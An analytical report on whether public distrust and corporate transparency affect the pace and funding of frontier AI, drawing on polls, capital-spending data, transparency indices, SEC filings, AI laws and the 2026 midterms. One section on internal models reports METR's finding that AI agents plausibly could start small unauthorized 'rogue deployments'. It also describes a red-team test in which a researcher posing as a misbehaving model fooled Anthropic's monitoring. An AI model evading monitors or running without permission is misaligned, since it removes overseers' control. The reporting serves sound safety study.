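# Whether public transparency and trust affect the pace and funding of advanced AI development

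## What is being asked, and how could openness or trust change the speed of AI?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They publish only part of what they know about their systems, and much of the public distrusts the technology. The question is whether either fact changes how fast AI advances or how easily developers raise money. People already act on guesses about the answer. Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem*, written when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, warns that negative sentiment "could undermine congressional and financial support" for research, but it gives no example of this happening.

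The warning does not appear to have come true in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compiles five American surveys, and in every one negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's series, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered the more excited by about two to one in November 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. Quinnipiac University summarized its March 2026 poll, in the title, as showing that Americans' use of AI was growing while their views of it soured. Meanwhile Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest data-center operators, spent $496.7 billion on data centers and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026. That was 93% more than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish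 finance site.

So widespread dislike is not enough by itself to stop the funding. It is much harder to say whether it has reduced funding a little, or will do so later.

### Terms

Transparency means information about AI development that reaches people outside the developer, and it matters who those people are. When Anthropic publishes a new model's test scores, the public, investors and competitors all receive them. When OpenAI delivered the trained parameters of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory on hard drives, one government customer gained access, and the public learned little more than that the delivery had happened.

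Developers face public scrutiny when journalists, researchers, legislators, courts or residents examine them and the examination could have consequences. A test report that nobody reads provides transparency without scrutiny. Residents who question a proposed data center before a council votes on it are scrutinizing the project, even if the company has told them almost nothing.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a developer, a regulator or an AI system without checking it oneself. Most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests, according to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). Risk perception is how likely and how serious people believe harm from AI to be. A third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose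 more data centers*, which reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Someone who thinks the danger is grave may still trust a regulator to handle it, and someone who thinks AI is harmless may still distrust the companies that sell it. Pollsters also ask about trust and risk separately. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) measures trust, while Quinnipiac's question about AI as a threat to human survival measures risk perception. Pew's "concerned or excited" item measures neither exactly, so "distrust" is only a loose label for its trend.

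Pace is the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, which is different from how fast companies release models or build data centers. If a company holds back a finished model for three months, its release is slower, but its pace may not have changed. A data center that opens late is a delay in construction. Funding is money for AI development from share sales, loans, company revenue, capital spending or governments. Capital spending is money that a company puts into long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

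### How pace and funding have moved

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks capability with an index that combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Models score higher by doing better on harder benchmarks, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the units are arbitrary, only the gap between models' scores is meaningful. Older scores can shift by a few points each time the index is refitted.

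| Year | Highest score on Epoch's index | Capital spending of the four companies, January–September |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | – |
| 2024 | 142.7 (o1) | – |
| 2025 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | $257.4 billion |
| 2026 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September) | $496.7 billion |

The scores up to 2025 come from one edition of Epoch AI's data, and the last score comes from another, reported by Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two editions differ by about a point on GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models have since taken the top of the index. Despite their scores, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch gave them real tasks from its own office.

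Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the rate rose in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The record rose 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, again about 15 a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown in that period. But the index is too imprecise to show a pause of a few weeks. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate.

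The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their January plans at $640 billion or more and calculates that their third-quarter spending alone was 84% of their total for 2024. Spending nearly doubled in a year while the index's slope stayed roughly the same. Buildings and chips take time to turn into better models, and extra money may buy less progress than it used to, so funding cannot be used to measure the pace of AI development. A shock to funding could take a year or more to affect capability, if it did at all.

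### The routes from cause to effect

Voters can slow AI only if they learn something that makes them see it as a danger, care enough to let it sway their vote, and elect officials who then pass and enforce a law that binds developers. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share of Americans who hold that view at 64%. By late October, the issue had reached the campaigns. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on The Washington Post, describes AI and data centers as important issues in the race for governor of Ohio and in the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, with some Republican candidates distancing themselves from the White House. But candidates' positions may not become law, and a law that answers voters' worries about jobs or electricity bills might not slow the growth of AI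 capabilities.

Where a data center requires local permission, a fairly small number of determined residents can hold it up without a national majority. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers, and still more oppose one in their own community. But residents control only the speed of construction at one site, and a company that loses in one county may build in the next. Local opposition slows AI development only if it reduces or delays the total supply of computing.

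Customers who distrust AI could refuse to pay for it, leaving developers with less revenue to spend on training, but that has not been the pattern so far. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October company results. Large customers can also insist on information that the public never gets. According to Defense One, the government version of ChatGPT lets analysts see how the model ranks its data sources. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's government business, calls that visibility essential for national-security work, so by her account openness helps OpenAI sell to the government.

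Investors set the price of capital, meaning the interest a company pays on its bonds and the share of ownership it must give up to raise a given sum. This route has become more important within a year. In the first nine months of 2025 the four companies took in $144.3 billion more cash from operations than they spent on fixed assets; in the same months of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion. A company that must borrow to build, rather than use its own cash, cannot ignore a nervous bond market. Investors did become nervous that autumn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their quarterly results. It attributes the loss to the cost of AI and shrinking cash flow, and does not mention public fear.

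Openness can affect the pace of development more directly inside a developer. Employees who learn of a bad test result can object, leave or talk to a journalist, and managers can postpone a release or halt a training run because they fear lawsuits, regulators or the harm itself. In 2026, some technology leaders publicly called for steps to slow AI down. Pacing, in that sense, means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety measures advance, while racing means developing at full speed. A public call for pacing requires little sacrifice, whereas halting a training run delays work and may reduce revenue. Even when a developer halts a run, it is hard to know whether outside pressure caused the halt, since managers might have done the same without public attention.

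Rivals respond to what they believe about each other. Mulligan told Defense One that she had once been fairly confident of a six-month to one-year lead over competitors, but now guessed that the lead over China was two months at most. Believing the lead is that small is a reason to move faster. Better information might show that the lead is larger and there is no need to rush, or that a competitor is so close behind that nobody dares to slow down.

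### One disclosure, several audiences

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 in late 2026 shows how a single announcement can put opposing pressures on the pace of AI development. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company said that the models matched or outperformed their recent predecessors on most measures of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and named outside bodies that had tested them. It also described an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed over 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, against 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

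A reader worried about losing control of AI may remember the thousand agents. An investor considering Anthropic's shares, which the company expected to list that same month, may see a strong product in which testers found no problems. A manager at Google may see a gap of almost nine points to close. Hindustan Times did not measure any of these reactions, but they are plausible, and some would speed up AI development while others would slow it. A disclosure's effect on pace is the sum of these reactions, so a total near zero could mean that two large effects cancelled out.

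The overall effect is harder to measure because responses occur at different speeds. Share prices move within hours, competitors may change their plans within weeks, and legislation can take years. A study limited to the days after an announcement will measure investors' reactions but miss the political response from voters.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Fear of AI may rise because AI advances, which would be reverse causation. Better models and bigger building projects give people more to worry about, so distrust and the pace of AI development can increase together even if distrust slows development. Since 2021, Americans have grown more worried about AI as it has improved faster, but this correlation doesn't prove that worry speeds up AI or that worry has no effect.

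Other things also delay projects. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion between July and October, at a time of strong opposition to data centers, but Fitzgerald traces the cut to late deliveries of capacity that Microsoft had ordered from other companies. Chips or electricity may have been short. An electricity shortage can delay a data center and also raise household bills, which turns residents against the data center. The opposition then looks like the cause of the delay when the shortage caused both, a problem statisticians call confounding. Late deliveries do not rule out an effect of opposition, however, since a supplier can be late because it is waiting for a permit.

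Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what companies would have spent in 2026 without the distrust. Suppose that public hostility had cut the four companies' planned spending by 5%. They would otherwise have planned to spend about $770 billion, and the roughly $730 billion they do plan to spend would still be a record. Record spending therefore doesn't rule out an effect of that size. Finding one requires a comparison, such as between counties with and without organized opposition, or between companies with and without a public scandal.

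### What each kind of evidence can show

Polls show what people say on a given date. They are good evidence for the first link of several routes but not for the later links, because telling an interviewer that AI moves too fast does not commit anyone to anything. Their results also depend on method. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% chose the middle answer, and a question without that option would have pushed them to one side or the other. Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so the answers are not perfectly comparable over time. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out online panels that anyone can join.

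An event study estimates how a share normally moves with the market, uses that to predict the share's return on the day of a piece of news, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. If a share fell 13% on a day when the market's movement implied a fall of 2%, the difference, called the abnormal return, would be −11%. That can be good evidence that investors cared about the news, provided that nothing else happened at the same time. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its third-quarter report, but the report contained heavy spending, negative cash flow and slower growth in search advertising, and the fall alone does not show how much each contributed. A lower share price also does not show that the company built anything more slowly.

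Case histories trace who knew what about a decision, who objected, and what changed afterward. They are the best way to tell whether a project was canceled because of local opposition or because it had already lost its power supply. But historians write about canceled data centers and abandoned reactors, and rarely about the many projects that went ahead despite protests, so a collection of cases will tend to overstate the effect of opposition.

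Formal models use assumptions about what developers want and know to work out what those developers would do. A model can show that two companies would both slow down if each could see the other's progress, and when that result reverses. Estimating the size of the effect among real companies requires measuring the model's inputs, such as how much a developer values being first and how much safety it gives up by hurrying.

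## How much can outsiders see of frontier AI development?

Much of the information needed for such measurements stays inside the companies. Outsiders can usually learn how well a released model performs and which safeguards its developer claims to have added, but rarely how much computing power went into it, what data it was trained on, or whether the developer's employees already use a better model.

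### What reaches the outside, and who receives it

Most public information about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, which reports on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its systems rather than the danger from one new model. The developer decides which tests to run and what to leave out of these documents.

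Outside evaluators see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk from its models, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Developers can still refuse access for future assessments.

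Databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, rely mostly on journalists. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which groups news reports by event, reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the counts depend heavily on how an incident is defined. The increase in recorded incidents could also reflect wider use of AI or closer press attention, as well as more harm.

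Employees can reveal what a company has chosen not to disclose, but their contracts may discourage them. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, now asks them about such policies. The company survey in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on whistleblowing and only three on the use of models inside the company.

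### What companies publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish about their general-purpose models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators and award a point for each required disclosure, whether or not the information is reassuring. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

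For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
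|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The 17-point fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 exaggerates how much companies' behavior changed. The researchers replaced many indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, which halves the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

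Some of the decline was probably real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14 even though both prepared their own reports, so the researchers did not just overlook their disclosures. But harder indicators could explain part of those losses. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved their scores under the same new rules.

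The Index also does not yet cover 2026. The third edition was still the latest in October, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results and advised caution about the changed criteria. That edition scored companies on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

Companies have kept their training data and computing largely secret in every edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In the 2023 edition, they satisfied on average 20% of the indicators on data and 17% of those on computing. In 2025, under different indicators, they satisfied 15% of those on the properties of their data and 26% of those on computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind their models.

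This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much progress a given amount of money buys. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it, so outside researchers must estimate the largest budgets. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable, and outsiders who use benchmarks to measure the pace of progress often cannot rule this out.

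Commercial incentives explain some of what companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Good capability results attract customers, while evidence of risk could help someone who later sues the company. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their training data, and a company that has spent heavily on computing power may not want rivals to know how it uses that power.

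Wan and colleagues argue that companies' own choices matter more than these pressures, because IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on resources while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. IBM's example shows that such disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do the same without much competitive harm, since IBM has less of a technical lead to protect.

Access to a model does not guarantee access to the facts about how its developer built it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had released the weights (the trained parameters) of their models assessed in the 2025 edition, so anyone with the hardware could run and modify them, but all three companies scored in the bottom half.

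### Models that only insiders use

Outsiders see each new model only some time after a company has built it, a delay called the deployment lag. Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

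Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a constant six-week lag between progress inside a company and what the public sees would hide less than two points. The measured pace would still be accurate, because every model would appear six weeks late, but a changing lag would distort it. If the lag grew from six weeks to six months during one year while progress inside the company continued at the same speed, the public would see only about 32 weeks of progress in that year. The index would rise by about 9 points instead of 15, and the public might conclude that development had slowed.

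METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined AI development that is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how their staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. Where results were easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgment or stealth. An unreleased model can therefore speed up development before any customer uses it, although METR's account does not establish by how much.

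METR also asked whether these agents could escape control. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

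System cards alone could not have supported these conclusions. Companies had told METR privately about some of the incidents it studied. A METR researcher also spent weeks at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and records. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it could read a model's written reasoning.

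The description of the report as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind comes from METR itself, in a document addressed to its supporters. The study covered only four companies, all of which agreed to take part, and readers cannot inspect the confidential evidence. It also covered only February and March. METR published it on May 19, at least seven weeks after that period ended, which is longer than the minimum of six weeks for which Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview unannounced.

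### What companies tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies whose shares trade in the United States to describe their material risks in public filings, including risks that their system cards may omit. Companies may be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if knowing about it would probably matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to trade or keep the company's securities. Companies therefore need not report a harm to other people unless it could also matter to investors.

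Supporters of this rule, called financial materiality, argue that harms to other people eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Critics favor impact materiality, which requires companies to disclose serious effects on people even when those effects cost the company nothing. Double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) tested how well the financial rule captures harms from AI. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. Most incidents involved no company registered with the SEC, and others lacked a filing before or after the event, which left 1,901 incidents for the comparison.

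The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to sort each incident and each warning in a company's filings into one of 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples and agreed closely with the models. For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it warned of that risk or reported the incident itself in its next regular filing.

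In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about that type of risk in one filing before the incident and one after. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in either filing.

In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), as in the Turkish case, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. Companies disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

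Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, a category that includes errors, false information and security weaknesses. They covered it for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To estimate how many, Allmendinger and colleagues made 1,000 random shuffles of the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They actually warned of 62% and 1%, so the number of risks they list does not explain why they warned of so few harms to society.

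The matching method was generous, because a vague sentence about AI could count as a warning. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, companies had no matching warning for 26% of incidents. After an incident, few companies changed their warnings to refer to it.

Disclosure to investors has nevertheless grown. Companies missed 68% of the incidents in 2022 but 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of harms to society barely improved, however, and companies missed 96% of those even after the start of 2024. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 2023 to 2024, then fell in 2025 to only slightly above its 2023 level. The two measures can diverge because a company can add a general warning about AI to its annual report without revealing anything about its training data or computing.

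Allmendinger and colleagues see their results as a case for double materiality, or for authorities that use fines to make such harms expensive for companies. They say the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities but not to the public, which weakens public pressure. This is their reply to the objection that securities law should serve investors and AI law should protect everyone else.

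Their evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that companies rarely disclose harms to society in filings. It cannot show why, because they observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost. An omitted incident may have been too small to matter to a company of Alphabet's size, and omitting it may have been legal. Investors can also learn about incidents from the press, so the share price may reflect an incident even if the filing omits it.

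The study leaves out some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private and filed no such reports. Its databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. A stock market listing would bring Anthropic under the disclosure rule.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

New laws also apply to private developers and cover some of the internal use that SEC filings and system cards leave out. The most important information often goes to officials rather than to the public.

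| Law | What the developer must disclose, and to whom | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Public: summary of training content. EU AI Office: technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the most powerful models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
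| California's SB 53 | Public: safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. State emergency office: critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | In force since January 2026; most incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public: safety protocols. State: safety incidents | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

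The EU supplements its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on a model before release. They publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. They must also make an initial report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Wan and colleagues found that the code's signatories scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, but mostly for information about how people may use the models. The separate duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

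SB 53 comes closest to addressing the deployment lag. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are normally due every three months, so a model could still be used internally for six weeks before the next one is due. These developers must also alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

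The public cannot see the internal-use summaries or the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymized information about incidents once a year. The law also protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, which could reveal information that a developer's own report omits. Its fines are small for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any that it covers.

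New York's law will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers and publish annual reports. New Yorkers will be able to read the developers' safety protocols themselves, but what they learn about incidents may depend on what the unit includes in its reports.

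## Does public distrust of AI turn into policy that slows it?

California, New York and the EU require frontier developers to report on their systems, but none requires them to slow down. Although most Americans think AI is moving too fast, a national law to slow it would face opposition from the president and part of the industry.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Polls throughout 2026 found that most respondents thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) recorded the highest figure, 71%, in a May poll with The Economist. Three weeks later YouGov found 65%, in a sample of 1,604 adult citizens (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% from a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC (the Associated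 Press and the University of Chicago's survey center). A Fox News poll had the lowest figure (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| February 17–23 | Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| May 9–11 | Economist/YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
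| May 29–June 1 | Economist/YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The fall from 71% to 65% in three weeks probably reflects a difference in the answer options rather than a change in opinion. The answers add up to 100% in the first YouGov poll and 88% in the second, which suggests that only the second let people say they were unsure. Among those who chose one of the three answers, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second. The table shows no clear rise over the year, although the pollsters' wording varies too much to detect a small one.

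None of these questions is about whether the government should act. A September 2025 Gallup poll came closer, finding that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). That question measured whether people would accept slower development to keep safety rules, not whether they want a slowdown for its own sake. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, the Associated Press reported.

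People who think AI is moving too fast do not always consider it harmful. In YouGov's first May poll, 79% of those aged 65 or over called the pace too fast, against 64% of those under 30. But in the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older, according to The Pulse of NH. More people in that poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of human extinction (33%). Security standards could address the first fear, and help for workers the second, without slowing AI.

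Many people also doubt the institutions that would have to slow AI. iDNES.cz reports that in the October poll, most Republicans and most Democrats thought Washington does too little to regulate AI. But only 36% of Fox's respondents in January were confident that the federal government could regulate it properly, slightly fewer than in 2023. Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A party can therefore gain little from the issue unless it persuades voters that it would do better.

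### Who wants AI slowed, and why it is hard to say what moves them

The AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) questioned 1,099 American adults online between May and July 2023. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a peer-reviewed analysis, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the answers to score support for slowing AI and support for bans from 1 to 7. The score for slowing AI combined responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. The score for bans combined responses to three statements about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

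The researchers then estimated how well trust and perceived risk predicted these scores, controlling for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. The coefficients below show how much support changes, in standard deviations (a measure of the spread of answers), when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, before adding perceived risk | Slowing AI, all predictors | Bans, all predictors |
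|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. Someone who scored 1.6 points higher on the risk scale tended to score about 0.8 points higher on support. Personal characteristics and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in support, while the full set of predictors explained 46%.

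Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government favor regulation, but in their data, people who said they trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI (a simple correlation of −0.28). People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose restraint. The association becomes positive only after controlling for trust in the companies and in the technology. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person could believe without trusting them. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

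A survey taken at one time can show that the same people fear AI and support restraining it, but not that the fear produced the support. Someone who wants AI stopped because it threatens their job may also rate its other dangers higher, and a tendency to agree with any survey statement would raise scores for both fear and support. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data and call for experiments.

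Experiments can provide better evidence because they randomly assign the information people receive, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Heinrich and Witko (2024), as summarized by Bullock and colleagues, found that presenting automation as a threat to jobs raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Information can therefore change opinion, at least for some people and when the subject is jobs. Warnings about loss of control might have a different effect, and many forms of regulation would not slow AI development.

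Trust and fear may lead to different policies in other countries. Bullock and colleagues cite a study from Singapore that linked greater trust in the government to regulate autonomous AI systems with greater acceptance of those systems.

Fear of AI can even accompany greater support for its use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 among 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much control a human had. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people who saw greater risks in AI would support military AI less, but those people supported it more.

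Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity because a dangerous technology is worse when only the enemy has it. This is a guess about motives, and the survey, like AIMS, is limited in what it can show about cause. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a more frightened public will always want less AI. A government could respond to such fears by restricting chatbots and increasing its military AI budget.

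### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Just before the November 3 elections, an NBC News poll found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue. In exit polls, however, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

Both numbers can be right, because a voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors. NBC's exit poll also had a "most important issue" question, but Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) shows that AI was not among its six options. The economy came first with 39%, and the state of democracy second with 33%. Some people worried about AI may have chosen the economy, because data centers can raise electricity bills. Reason's *It was a data center election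 after all* (2026) makes this argument and adds that practically nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024.

Neither question shows how many people would have voted differently without the issue. Democrats won a majority in the House and gained Senate seats in states including Texas, Ohio and North Carolina, but 63% of voters disapproved of President Trump's performance, which gave them other reasons to vote against his party. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer distinguished the parties. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used the message most in districts where they were already struggling.

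Some candidates believed that unease about data centers would win them votes. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on it and beat Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote major AI laws in their states, won seats in the House. Whether or not AI decided their races, Congress gains two members who know how to draft such laws.

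### What the industry's money achieved

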